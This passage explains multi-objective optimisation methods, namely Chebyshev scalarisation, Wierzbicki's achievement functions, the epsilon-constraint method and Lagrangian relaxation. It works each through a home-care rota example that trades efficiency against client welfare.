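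Another approach moves the ideal point. *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024), a paper on choosing features for a software product's next release, describes a method by Dächert and colleagues that starts with a box whose opposite corners are the two ends of the front. The method uses the best corner of the box as a local ideal point. If the solver finds a new outcome inside the box, the method splits the box in two at that outcome and searches both parts.

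In the home-care example, the first box runs from A to D. If the weights are the inverses of the box's width and height, 1/60 and 1/80, A and D both score 1 and any plan inside the box scores less. B has the lowest score, 0.625, followed by C with 0.67. The box from B to D has its own ideal point, (90, 90), and C has the lowest score there, 0.7. The remaining boxes are empty, so once the two ends are known, five searches complete the front without anyone guessing a weight. Clímaco and Pascoal (2016) also move the reference point during the search, to find both supported and unsupported outcomes of integer problems with two objectives.

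Such a search produces the whole front, but the software still needs one λ and one ideal point to choose a plan from it.

### Dependence on the ideal point and on units

The ideal point depends on which plans exist, including plans that nobody would choose. Suppose the company's analysts add a skeleton service with an efficiency of 130 and a client welfare of 0. The ideal point moves to (130, 90), and every old plan falls 30 points further short on efficiency. With equal weights, A now scores 40, B 25, C 35 and D 45, and the skeleton service scores 45. Adding the skeleton service changes the winner from C to B, even though the new plan ties for last place. With a weighted sum on fixed scales, a new plan may win but never changes the order of the old ones.

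One can defend the change. If 130 is attainable, an efficiency of 60 is a larger sacrifice than it seemed. But the clients of a company that switched from C to B would lose 15 points of welfare because of a plan that the company never meant to run, and they could reasonably ask why it should count. Fixing the ideal point in advance avoids the problem, at the price of asking somebody to justify the point. (Letting people name the target levels themselves leads to achievement functions.)

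Units also affect which option is selected. If the company recorded efficiency on a scale with twice as many points, all the efficiency shortfalls would double, and equal weights would select B. The usual remedy is to divide each objective by its range. *A study of column generation embedded in scalarization methods* (2026) does this for a cutting-stock problem, where a factory cuts large pieces of material into the sizes that customers order. Miettinen repeats Steuer's advice to use the rescaled values only in the calculations and to show people the original ones.

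Rescaling by range can also change which plan is selected. On the home-care front, efficiency ranges over 60 points and welfare over 80. B's worst shortfall is 62.5% of a range (welfare) and C's is 67% (efficiency), so equal weights select B on the rescaled objectives but C on the raw scores. Neither setting is neutral, but the company can still get C after rescaling by lowering λ. Units and ideal points do not affect which plans can be selected by varying λ, as long as the ideal point is at least as good as every plan on every objective.

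A follower of Harsanyi has a deeper objection if the two scores are utilities in his sense. If the company ranks the coin toss between B and D by its expected scores of (65, 65), the toss has a worst weighted shortfall of 17.5, which is better than B's 25 and D's 30. An expected-utility ranking never places a lottery above both of its outcomes. If the company instead averages the two plans' worst shortfalls, the toss scores 27.5 and ranks below C, which scores 20, even though the toss gives both groups a higher expected utility than C does. Either way, the rule violates one of Harsanyi's premises, and someone who chooses it out of concern for whoever is worst off has to reject that premise openly.

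### Ties and two repairs

The score depends only on the worst shortfall, so improving anything else does not lower it. Suppose the software finds a variant of C at (60, 50), with the same efficiency and 5 points less welfare. Its shortfalls are both 40, so with equal weights it scores 20, the same as C. The variant is weakly Pareto optimal, so its winning is consistent with the theorem, and a solver that stops at the first optimum may return it.

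A unique winner is always Pareto optimal, and so is at least one plan in any tie. But Miettinen notes that uniqueness is usually difficult to check, so a cautious user needs a way to break ties.

Steuer and Choo's original procedure adds a small multiple of the total shortfall. The optimiser then minimises the *augmented* function

max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(x)) + ρ[(z₁ − f₁(x)) + … + (zₘ − fₘ(x))],

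where ρ is a small positive number. With ρ = 0.001, C scores 20.075 and the variant 20.08, so C wins. Any improvement on any objective now lowers the score, which makes every winner Pareto optimal.

The added sum tilts the two arms of the right angle, making the corner too wide to fit into every dent. In the example, with equal weights, C loses to B once ρ exceeds a third. At ρ = 0.4, a λ of 0.45 still selects C, but when ρ exceeds about 0.55, no λ can select C, as was the case with the weighted sum.

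On a finite list of plans, a small enough ρ always keeps the whole front within reach, but on a continuous front there may be no such ρ. If moving away from a plan can gain more than 1 + λ/ρ points of welfare for each point of efficiency given up, the method cannot select that plan, because the gain lowers the added sum by more than the loss can raise the total score. With ρ = 0.001 and λ close to 1, the limit is about 1,000 to 1. The outcome (100, 20) on the rounded square is improperly efficient in Geoffrion's sense, which means the trade-offs available there exceed every such limit. Any fixed ρ therefore puts it out of reach, though few people would want it.

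The choice of ρ is thus mainly a practical matter. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) notes that too large a value can prevent unsupported outcomes from being selected, while too small a value can cause numerical difficulties. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* rescales all criteria to the range 0 to 1, multiplies each term of the sum by its weight, and sets ρ to 0.001.

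The refined version of Steuer and Choo's procedure avoids ρ by working in two stages. The optimiser first minimises the worst weighted shortfall. If several plans tie, it then minimises the total shortfall among them. C and its variant tie at 20 in the first stage, and the second selects C because its total is lower, at 75 against 80. Miettinen reports Steuer's proof that every solution of this *lexicographic* version is Pareto optimal, and that every Pareto optimal plan is the unique solution for some weights. It is the better repair on this count, since its solutions match the front exactly. However, it requires a second optimisation for each set of weights, in which the solver must hold the first result fixed.

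### Kinks and the smooth version

The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, which is often where the best compromise lies. This is harmless for many solvers. Miettinen gives the standard reformulation, which introduces an extra variable α and minimises it subject to α ≥ λᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(x)) for every i. If the objectives and constraints are linear, the new problem is too.

Gradient methods, which nearly all neural network training relies on, improve a plan by small steps in the direction of steepest improvement. They have more trouble with Chebyshev scalarisation because that direction comes entirely from whichever objective is currently worst. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, describe how the direction can jump abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. A step that improves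 efficiency makes welfare the worst objective, the next step favours welfare, and the plan zigzags towards the corner. Lin and colleagues explain that, on a convex problem, a standard method for functions with kinks needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the optimum, compared with 1/ε for smooth functions. For an ε of 0.01, that is 10,000 steps against 100, ignoring constant factors.

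Their remedy replaces the maximum by a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp. For objectives that are maximised, the optimiser minimises

μ log( exp(λ₁(z₁ − f₁(x))/μ) + … + exp(λₘ(zₘ − fₘ(x))/μ) ),

where μ > 0 is the smoothing parameter. The exponentials magnify differences, so for small μ the largest shortfall dominates the sum. The smooth score is never below the worst weighted shortfall and never exceeds it by more than μ log m. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) carries the same bound over to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

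With equal weights, the home-care plans score as follows.

| Plan | Worst weighted shortfall | Smooth score, μ = 5 | Smooth score, μ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| B | 25 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| C | 20 | 22.4 | 29.2 |
| D | 30 | 30.0 | 31.9 |
| E | 25 | 26.6 | 33.1 |

At μ = 5, C still wins. The bound guarantees this because smoothing can add at most 5 × log 2, about 3.5 points, and C leads by 5. At μ = 15, smoothing can add up to 10.4 points, and B wins. Among the Pareto optimal plans, smoothing adds the most to C because its two weighted shortfalls, 20 and 17.5, are nearly equal, so both now count. B's shortfalls are 5 and 25, so the smaller one adds little.

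This happens because the gradient is a weighted sum of the objectives' own gradients, with weights that depend on the outcome and become more equal as μ increases. At μ = 5, efficiency would receive 62% of the weight at C, where the two shortfalls are close, and only 2% at B, where welfare's shortfall is much larger. At μ = 15, the shares are 54% and 21%. As μ increases further, both approach 50%, which is efficiency's share under equal fixed weights. More smoothing therefore makes the method behave more like the weighted sum, including its inability to reach some trade-offs.

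Lin and colleagues prove that every Pareto optimal outcome can be reached if μ is below some threshold. They assume that the front is smooth with bounded curvature, and that every weakly Pareto optimal outcome on it is also Pareto optimal. If the front has no dents, any μ works. Their assumptions do not hold for a list of five plans, but the same pattern appears there. At μ = 15, a λ of 0.45 still selects C, while at μ = 20 no λ does. With strictly positive weights, the smooth version always selects a Pareto optimal outcome, so it needs no separate repair for ties. At μ = 5, for example, the variant of C scores 23.5 and loses to C.

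The threshold depends on how deep the dents are, which nobody knows before solving the problem, so μ has to be a guess. Lin and colleagues tried four values between 0.01 and 1 on five engineering design problems and measured how much of the true front each result missed. No value was best on all five. On the design of a rocket injector, μ = 1 did worse than the ordinary, unsmoothed Chebyshev function, with an error of 0.032 against 0.027. The effect of a given μ also depends on the scale of the scores. If the company divided its scores by 100 and left μ at 5, the smoothing would be a hundred times as strong, and equal weights would select B. Murillo-González and colleagues argue that a fixed μ is especially hard to tune in reinforcement learning, where the scale of the scores drifts as the program improves. They instead adjust μ during training, lowering it for precision and raising it again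 when the objectives' gradients conflict.

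## Achievement functions: starting from target levels

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every plan on the front, but someone still has to supply the weights and the ideal point. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, proposed asking people what level they would like on each objective, because he thought they could answer that more easily. The home-care manager might answer 70 for efficiency and 60 for welfare. The pair (70, 60) is her *reference point*, and the computer looks for a plan that matches or improves on it.

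His main argument comes from everyday life. He writes that when he goes shopping, he knows he needs milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and if he has enough money he might add a toy or a garden tool. He thinks about goals and how to improve on them, and says he makes decisions as a science manager in much the same way. He also suspects that a senior official asked a long series of questions about which alternative she prefers will send the analyst away.

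A more technical argument for target levels comes from economic planning with linear models. A linear programme has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set, so its plans tend to be extreme. Wierzbicki caricatures the result as investing the whole national product for two years and then consuming all of it for three. Adding more objectives with weights doesn't help, because the weighted sum is still linear. With an achievement function, a planner can set a sensible path for consumption and investment as the target and get a plan close to it.

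The evidence that people are good at naming targets is thin. *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (Wierzbicki, 1979) cites work by the psychologist Amos Tversky as an example of how attempts to measure people's utility functions often conflict with the theory. That is a reason to doubt that utility functions describe people well, but it doesn't show that people can name targets well.

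### The achievement function

Let rᵢ be the target for objective i. The *achievement scalarising function* gives each plan the score

s(x) = min over i of kᵢ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) + ε[k₁(f₁(x) − r₁) + … + kₘ(fₘ(x) − rₘ)],

and the optimiser maximises it. The difference fᵢ(x) − rᵢ is the plan's surplus over the target, which is negative if the plan falls short. The kᵢ are positive scaling factors, and ε is a small positive number. The first part of the score is the smallest scaled surplus. The small sum removes weakly Pareto optimal results, as in the augmented Chebyshev function. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, treats the version with every kᵢ equal to 1 as the prototype.

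With that equal scaling, and leaving out the small sum, the home-care plans score as follows. Higher is better.

| Plan | Target (70, 60) | Target (90, 50) | Target (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | −40 | −40 |
| B | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| C | −10 | −30 | 5 |
| D | −30 | −50 | −10 |
| E | −20 | −40 | 0 |

No plan attains the target (70, 60). C comes closest, falling 10 points short on efficiency and 5 on welfare. No plan attains (90, 50) either. B comes closest to that target, matching it on efficiency and falling 10 points short on welfare. Plan E meets the target (50, 50) exactly, but the method returns C, which is better than E on both objectives.

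With equal scaling, only the gap between the two targets affects which plan wins. Lowering both targets by 10 raises every plan's smallest surplus by 10, so the order stays the same. A wins when the efficiency target is more than 80 points above the welfare target, and B wins when it is between 20 and 80 points above. C wins when the efficiency target is between 20 points above and 15 points below the welfare target, and D wins when it is more than 15 points below.

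If the reference point is the ideal point, the function is the Chebyshev function with equal weights and the sign reversed. Wierzbicki shows that other targets correspond to other Chebyshev weights if one divides each surplus by the distance from the target to the best possible value. The target (90, 50) is 10 points below the ideal efficiency and 40 below the ideal welfare, so the weights on efficiency and welfare are in the ratio 4 to 1. Chebyshev scalarisation also selects B at those weights. The main difference is therefore that the manager specifies target levels instead of weights.

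Setting a target also prevents the skeleton service from changing the winner from C to B, as it did under the Chebyshev method when its outcome of (130, 0) moved the ideal point. With fixed scales and a target of (70, 60), the skeleton service scores −60 and C still wins. Each plan's score depends only on its own outcome and the target, so adding a plan cannot reorder the others.

### The properties Wierzbicki requires

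*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) derives the achievement function from an imaginary office in which a boss sets target levels and the staff works out a plan. If the targets are out of reach, the staff should get as close as possible. If they are only just attainable, the staff should deliver exactly what the boss asked for. If they can be exceeded, the staff should improve on them without asking the boss about every detail.

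Two formal requirements express this behaviour:

- *Order preservation*: if one outcome dominates another, it scores higher. The winner is then always Pareto optimal.
- *Order representation*: an outcome scores zero or more exactly when it meets every target. The highest score then shows whether the targets are attainable.

A continuous function cannot fully satisfy both order representation and order preservation. Suppose an outcome matches the efficiency target and beats the welfare target by 20. It dominates the target point, which scores zero, so order preservation requires it to score above zero. By continuity, the score stays above zero if the outcome loses a tiny amount of efficiency, even though it now misses a target. Wierzbicki therefore allows either requirement to be weakened slightly. Without the small sum, the function represents the order exactly but does not fully preserve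 it. Adding the sum preserves the order, but a plan that narrowly misses a target can then score just above zero.

These properties let the boss reach A, B, C and D by moving the target alone. If she names C's outcome, (60, 55), as the target, C scores 0. Every other plan is worse than C on at least one objective, so its smallest surplus is negative. The best of them is E, at −10. The same argument works for any Pareto optimal outcome, whatever the shape of the front, provided ε is small enough for the trade-offs there. According to Wierzbicki, small changes in the target also produce small changes in the outcome on a continuous front, unless the front has gaps.

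### Why distance and goal programming stop too early

Choosing the plan nearest to the target may seem simpler. *Goal programming*, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed before Wierzbicki's work, does roughly this by minimising a measure of deviation from the goals. For the target (70, 60), the nearest plan is C, which the achievement function also selects.

The two methods differ when the target is too easy. For (50, 50), minimising distance selects E, which matches the target exactly. No plan matches (52, 52) exactly, but E is 2.8 points away and C is 8.5 points away, so minimising distance still selects E, even though E misses both targets and C exceeds both. Distance counts a surplus as an error, just as it does a shortfall. A version of goal programming that counts only shortfalls avoids this mistake, but for (50, 50) it ranks C and E equally, so the solver may return either.

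According to Wierzbicki, goal programming corresponds to what the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, in which people look for something that meets their aspirations and stop when they find it. Wierzbicki thinks this describes people well, but sees no reason for a computer to stop once it has met the targets. He calls the achievement function's behaviour *quasi-satisficing* because the search aims for the targets but keeps improving the result after meeting them.

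Milan Zeleny had proposed another remedy, allowing only goals far enough beyond what is attainable. Minimising the distance to the goal then gives Pareto optimal outcomes, but Wierzbicki objects that restricting people to unrealistic goals removes the main attraction of naming goals.

### Naming targets, looking and revising

Wierzbicki did not expect anyone to name the right target at the first attempt. His interactive procedure has four steps.

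1. The computer maximises each objective separately and shows the results. For the home-care company, these are A and D.
2. The manager names a target for every objective.
3. The computer returns the plan with the highest achievement score. It also shifts one target at a time, by the distance between the original target and the outcome, and shows the plans that the shifted targets produce.
4. The manager accepts a plan or changes her targets, and the computer repeats step 3.

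Suppose she starts with targets of (90, 50) and gets B. A welfare of 40 seems too low to her, so she raises the welfare target to 60, but the computer still returns B. She can infer that no plan with an efficiency above 70 has a welfare above 40, so she must give up at least 20 points of efficiency to get more welfare. She lowers the efficiency target to 75, the computer returns C, and she accepts. She never has to say how many points of efficiency a point of welfare is worth.

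Wierzbicki proves that the gap between target and outcome shrinks to zero if the attainable set is convex and each revision moves the target a minimum share of the way towards the front, within limits set by the outcomes shown. He considers the proof less important because, in his experience, people accept a plan after a few rounds. The computer can then work out the weights their choice implies and show them the trade-off they have made. This works for an outcome where the set is locally convex, but C has no such weights.

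### A forest model and a gear unit

Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, built the method into an IBM mainframe system at IIASA that could handle up to 99 objectives. They tested it on a linear model of the forest sector with twenty objectives, two for each of ten time periods. The user suggested values for the objectives, and the system calculated a Pareto optimal plan near them. The three researchers, who were judging their own system, found the approach very satisfactory, partly because the idea was simple enough to implement and use easily.

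Wierzbicki cites psychological studies which suggest that people struggle to evaluate more than seven to nine separate numbers together, but he argues that they can judge a curve over time as a single thing. On this view, a user who sets twenty targets by drawing two curves over ten periods has only two things to judge.

Kallio and colleagues also planned for the system to learn from the user's revisions. If she preferred one outcome to another, the system would then consider only plans that some weighted sum consistent with her answers could select. This is reasonable for a linear model, whose front has no dents, but for the home-care company it would rule out C. Such learning could therefore remove one of the method's chief advantages.

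Wierzbicki describes in more detail a session to design a gear unit, using a program from Warsaw that grew out of joint work with IIASA. The objectives were to reduce the unit's volume and the width of its toothed wheel. The user first set arbitrary levels for these and for the diameters of two shafts, which the program could not meet. The user then took levels from a specialist's published design, and the program came close to matching them. When the user relaxed the shaft requirements and asked for improvement, both objectives improved.

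The last step illustrates the benefit of continuing past an attainable target. The session used a slightly altered model, so the specialist's design may have been Pareto optimal in the original, and the result does not show that he had done badly. The example is also a demonstration by the method's inventor rather than a report from a factory.

### Groups whose members want different things

In many organisations, no single person can name the targets. Wierzbicki describes a procedure by Kallio and Lewandowski in which each member names a target for their own objective. The computer finds a Pareto optimal outcome for the combined targets. Each member must then move their target towards that outcome by at least an agreed fraction of the distance, and the process repeats until they agree or someone refuses.

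In a fuller version, every member names targets for all the objectives, including other people's. The computer finds the outcome for the average of these targets, as well as the outcome each member's targets would give alone. Suppose the home-care manager names (90, 50) and a clients' representative names (50, 90). Alone, the manager's targets give B and the representative's give D, while their average, (70, 70), gives C. If each moves their targets halfway towards C, they still get B and D, but if each then moves half the remaining distance, both get C. They have then agreed on an outcome that no weighted sum could have selected, although both started with supported outcomes.

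The averaging can also reward exaggeration. If the manager opens with (100, 10) instead, the average becomes (75, 50) and the computer proposes B. Wierzbicki recognises that a member may refuse to continue because her first demands were modest compared with everyone else's. He suggests starting again with new targets if the others agree, or bringing in a mediator if they don't.

He finds it harder to deal with a member who thinks equal treatment is unfair because that member could achieve more alone. If this member is willing to cooperate, the computer lets him make his own decisions in a simulation while it acts for the others. It then looks for a Pareto optimal plan that guarantees him the level he achieved there. If he is not willing, the computer plays against him to show what he could lose. The procedure therefore takes bargaining power into account, which may be realistic but does little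 to help clients who have none.

When the targets leave a surplus, the group also has to divide it. One of Wierzbicki's functions maximises the total gain as long as the smallest individual gain is at least a fixed share of the total. Choosing that share is an ethical decision, although it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the company and the clients agree on (35, 35) as a starting point. C gives them gains of 25 and 20, B gives 55 and 5, and D gives 5 and 55. If the smallest gain has to be at least a quarter of the total, C ranks first. If a twelfth is enough, B and D tie for first, because each has a total gain of 60 against C's 45.

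### Scales, habits and low targets

The most obvious objection is that the scaling factors are effectively weights. If the company counts each efficiency point three times, C's shortfall of 10 on efficiency counts as 30, so the target (70, 60) returns B instead of C even though the manager has not changed her mind.

Wierzbicki replies that every measurement needs a scale and that choosing a reasonable one is not the same as choosing trade-offs. The user can also correct for the scale's effect by moving the target. For example, the target (60, 55) returns C even when efficiency is counted three times. This answers the objection when someone looks at the result and revises the target, but not when software receives one target and issues rotas unattended, because the scales then partly determine what the clients get.

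Wierzbicki gave a better reply in later work, which lets people name two levels for each objective. The *aspiration level* would be good to achieve, and the *reservation level* is one the plan should achieve if at all possible. Each objective scores 0 at its reservation level and 1 at its aspiration level. Suppose the manager aspires to 90 for efficiency and 60 for welfare, with a reservation level of 40 for both. C gets 40% of the way from reservation to aspiration on efficiency and 75% on welfare, so its lower score is 0.4. B reaches the aspiration level on efficiency but only the reservation level on welfare, so its lower score is 0 and C wins. With the aspiration levels alone and equal scaling, B would have won. The ranges are 50 points for efficiency and 20 for welfare, so a welfare point counts two and a half times as much as an efficiency point. This ratio is still a weight, but it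 comes from levels that a client's family can understand and dispute.

Another worry is that people will choose what they already have as their target. Wierzbicki even suggests taking targets for an economic plan from past consumption and investment. The method can improve on a wasteful status quo, since a company that runs E and names its current scores gets C. But if the company runs A and names (100, 10), it gets A back, as required. The shifted targets in step 3 don't help, because the distance between target and outcome is zero, so the shift is also zero. The manager has only the extreme plans from step 1 to remind her that D exists.

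Low welfare targets can also lead to low welfare. With an efficiency target of 50, lowering the welfare target from 50 to 10 changes the plan from C to B and lowers the clients' welfare by 15 points. The method limits the loss, since B's welfare of 40 is still far above the target. The clients lose only when the welfare target is lower than the efficiency target. Lowering both targets from 50 to 20 does them no harm, because the method still returns C.

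A high target does not fully protect the clients either. With the target (90, 50), the function selected a plan with a welfare of 40 instead of 50, because its targets are goals rather than guaranteed minimums. A company that owes its clients a welfare of at least 50 has to impose that level as a constraint.

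## The epsilon-constraint method: setting a floor on welfare

In the epsilon-constraint method, the optimiser compares only plans that meet such a minimum. The method suits people who think a company should secure certain goods first and optimise everything else afterwards. Some home-care planners already treat continuity of care and punctuality this way.

Yacov Haimes, Leon Lasdon and David Wismer introduced the method in *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971), a two-page paper on fitting a model to a system while also optimising the system. The optimiser maximises one objective fₖ(x) over the plans that satisfy

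fⱼ(x) ≥ εⱼ for every other objective j.

The numbers εⱼ are the floors, and they are the method's only parameters apart from the choice of k.

### Raising the floor

If the home-care company maximises efficiency subject to a welfare floor, the floor selects the plan as follows.

| Welfare floor | Winner | Efficiency | Client welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | A | 100 | 10 |
| above 10, up to 40 | B | 90 | 40 |
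| above 40, up to 55 | C | 60 | 55 |
| above 55, up to 90 | D | 40 | 90 |
| above 90 | none | – | – |

A manager who wants welfare of at least 50 sets the floor at 50 and gets C, the plan that no weighted sum can select. E also meets the floor but is less efficient.

Efficiency falls in steps as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 41 to 55 doesn't reduce efficiency, because C already provides 55. Raising it from 55 to 56 rules out C and leaves only D, which lowers efficiency by 20 points. The clients' welfare rises by 35 points, although the manager asked for only one more.

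The result also depends on which objective has the floor. With a welfare floor of 35, the company runs B and the clients get 40. If it sets a floor of 35 on efficiency and maximises welfare, it runs D and the clients get 90. Once the floors are met, only the maximised objective affects the choice, so a welfare floor guarantees the clients a minimum but gives no weight to welfare above it.

The method needs no ideal point and no common scale. The skeleton service, with a welfare of 0, falls below any positive floor and so cannot affect the choice between the other plans. Recording efficiency in different units doesn't affect the choice either. If the company rescores its welfare questionnaire without changing the order of the scores, it only has to convert the floor to the new scale.

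### Why the method reaches every Pareto optimal plan

Miettinen proves three theorems about the method, and none of them assumes that the attainable set is convex.

The epsilon-constraint method can reach every Pareto optimal plan. A plan x° is Pareto optimal if and only if, for every choice of the maximised objective, it solves the problem with the floors on the other objectives set at x°'s own values. To prove the "only if" direction, suppose x° is Pareto optimal but fails to solve one of these problems. Then some other plan meets all the floors and has more of the maximised objective. That plan dominates x°, which contradicts x°'s Pareto optimality.

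Now suppose x° is not Pareto optimal. Then some plan dominates it and is better on at least one objective, say i. That plan meets every floor set at x°'s values, so x° does not maximise i subject to those floors. C passes the test for both objectives because it has the highest efficiency of the plans with welfare of at least 55, and the highest welfare of the plans with efficiency of at least 60.

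The second theorem holds for any choice of floors. If the problem has only one solution, that solution is Pareto optimal. A plan that dominated it would also meet the floors and have at least as much of the maximised objective, so it would be a second solution. Without uniqueness, the third theorem guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

The method also reaches every plan that weighted sums reach. If a plan maximises a weighted sum with a positive weight on efficiency, it also has the highest efficiency of all plans with at least its welfare, because a more efficient plan with no less welfare would have a higher sum. The converse holds for convex problems but can fail for others, as in the case of C.

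### Ties and the augmented version

With a welfare floor of 50, C and its variant at (60, 50) tie again because both are feasible and have an efficiency of 60, so the solver may return either. Checking uniqueness is as hard as it was for the Chebyshev function, and Miettinen notes that the first theorem's test requires solving a separate problem for each objective.

George Mavrotas's augmented version breaks such ties by adding a small reward for exceeding the floors. In the form given by Mavrotas and Florios (2013), in *An improved version of the augmented ε-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, the optimiser maximises

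f₁(x) + δ(S₂/r₂ + … + Sₘ/rₘ), subject to fⱼ(x) − Sⱼ = εⱼ and Sⱼ ≥ 0 for j = 2, …, m.

Here Sⱼ is the plan's surplus over the floor on objective j, rⱼ is the range of that objective, and δ is a number between 0.000001 and 0.001. Welfare ranges from 10 to 90 on the home-care front, so r is 80. With δ = 0.001, C scores slightly more than 60 because of its surplus of 5, while the variant scores exactly 60. The reward never exceeds 0.001 here, so it cannot outweigh a whole point of efficiency. The improved version also divides the second term of the sum by 10, the third by 100 and so on, so the solver breaks ties in a fixed order of priority.

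Miettinen calls the method ad hoc when someone sets the floors in advance, because that person cannot be sure which floors will produce the outcome she wants. A manager who sets a floor of 56 does not learn that a floor of 55 would have given her 20 more points of efficiency. To avoid this, the software can run through a grid of floors and show her all the results. The surplus is also useful here, because the software can use it to identify floors to skip.

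For the home-care company, the whole-number floors from 10 to 90 make a grid of 81 problems. The first returns A with no surplus. A floor of 11 returns B with a surplus of 29, so the next 29 floors must also return B and the software skips them. It then solves for 41, which returns C with a surplus of 14, and for 56, which returns D with a surplus of 34. Solving these four problems is enough to find the whole front. A coarser grid can miss plans. For example, floors of 10, 50 and 90 would return A, C and D but not B.

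The grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. GAMS's *eps-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, a published program for the augmented method, plans electricity generation with three objectives, minimising cost, carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on imported fuel. Eleven levels for each of the two constrained objectives make 121 combinations, which yield 18 different plans. That model is linear, so weighted sums could have reached the same plans. Home-care rotas have whole-number variables. According to GAMS, the method's advantage over weights is clearer in such models, where it can also produce unsupported outcomes.

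### Replacing the floor with a multiplier

These guarantees assume that the solver enforces the floor. That can be expensive, because the welfare score depends on every carer's round, so the floor ties together decisions that the solver might otherwise make separately. *Lagrangian relaxation* removes the constraint and puts a price on it instead. For a floor of 50, the solver maximises

efficiency + λ(welfare − 50),

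where λ ≥ 0 is the *multiplier*. A plan loses λ points for each point of welfare below the floor and gains λ points for each point above it. The term −50λ is the same for every plan, so the ranking depends only on efficiency + λ × welfare. The floor has become a weighted sum.

This is usually harmless on a convex problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, proves that if a suitable multiplier exists, the constrained optimum of a convex problem also optimises the relaxed score with that multiplier. On a smooth front, the multiplier is also the rate at which efficiency falls as the floor rises. On the rounded square, for example, a welfare floor of 68 gives the outcome (84, 68) with a multiplier of 0.75, so raising the floor by one point would lower efficiency by about 0.75 points.

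The five plans have no such multiplier for a floor of 50.

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 50 | A |
| 0.5 | 80 | 85 | 62.5 | 60 | 50 | B |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 80 | 50 | B and D |
| 1.5 | 40 | 75 | 67.5 | 100 | 50 | D |

The highest score in each row is an upper limit on the efficiency of any plan that meets the floor. Such a plan has a welfare of at least 50, so its relaxed score is at least its efficiency, and the highest score in the row is at least as large as that relaxed score. The lowest limit is 80, at a multiplier of 1, where B and D tie. The true optimum is C, with an efficiency of 60. The difference of 20 is the *duality gap*.

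The figure of 80 is the average efficiency of a mixture of four parts B to one part D, which has an average welfare of exactly 50. The company may or may not be able to use such a mixture, but no single plan with an efficiency of 80 meets the floor.

Miettinen emphasises that duality gaps do not affect the epsilon-constraint method itself. An exact solver can use the limit of 80 to discard unpromising options and keep searching until it finds C. The method can miss options like C only when the software accepts the solution to the relaxed problem as the answer.

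### A solver that adjusts the multiplier

Many solvers search for the multiplier λ automatically, raising it when the current plan misses the floor and lowering it when the plan exceeds the floor. Suppose the company's solver starts at λ = 0 and changes λ by 0.012 for each point of shortfall or surplus.

It first selects A, which is 40 points short, so λ rises to 0.48. B now wins but is 10 points short, so λ rises by 0.12 each round until it reaches 1.08. D then wins with a surplus of 40 points, which lowers λ to 0.60. B wins the next four rounds, D wins the fifth, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Smaller steps would only slow the alternation, since no value of λ selects C.

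Over the cycle, efficiency averages 80 and welfare averages 50, which exactly matches the Lagrangian limit. In a log that records only averages, the company would therefore appear to meet its floor, although four out of five of the selected plans breach it. If the solver stops when its time runs out, it will probably return B, which leaves the clients 10 points below the floor. If it instead keeps the best plan that met the floor, it returns D, which is 20 points less efficient than C.

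Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure on a continuous problem. Its two objectives, restated for maximisation, are 1 − cos x and 1 − sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. The front is a quarter circle that bends towards the origin, so every outcome except the two ends lies in the dent. With a floor on the second objective, any fixed multiplier below 1 selects the end that falls below the floor, while any multiplier above 1 selects the other end, which exceeds the floor but greatly reduces the first objective.

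The simple multiplier adjustment described above does not converge on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues got it to converge by damping the adjustments, so that the multiplier responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. With enough damping, the method found the correct solution at every floor they tested. They describe damping as equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for violations. The penalty bends the lines of equal score, so they can touch points inside a dent.

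A simpler change also works on a short list of plans. The company can penalise welfare shortfalls without rewarding surpluses. With a floor of 50 and a penalty of 4 points of efficiency for each missing point of welfare, C scores 60, B and E score 50, D scores 40 and A scores −60. D no longer benefits from its surplus of 40, which put it ahead of C at high multipliers. C wins with any penalty above 3 points, but with a penalty of 2 points, B wins with 70 and leaves the clients below the floor. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

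A fixed multiplier that meets a constraint can be hard to find, even if one exists. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed multipliers spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. Adjusting the multiplier during training hit the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed multiplier that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed multiplier that worked, so the experiment is evidence that tuning takes effort, but it doesn't show that a fixed multiplier couldn't meet the target.

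### The dispute over entitlements

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, object to using constraints for this purpose at all. They grant that one can maximise efficiency subject to a limit on inequity, but argue that this gives "no principled way of regulating the trade-off". They would rather have the modeller choose a social welfare function, because choosing one forces her to decide how to balance fairness against efficiency. One candidate is the Hooker–Williams function, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes as a combination of total utility with concern for the worst-off person. (In their July 2022 revision, *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker repeat the case for welfare functions but leave the sentence about constraints out of that passage.)

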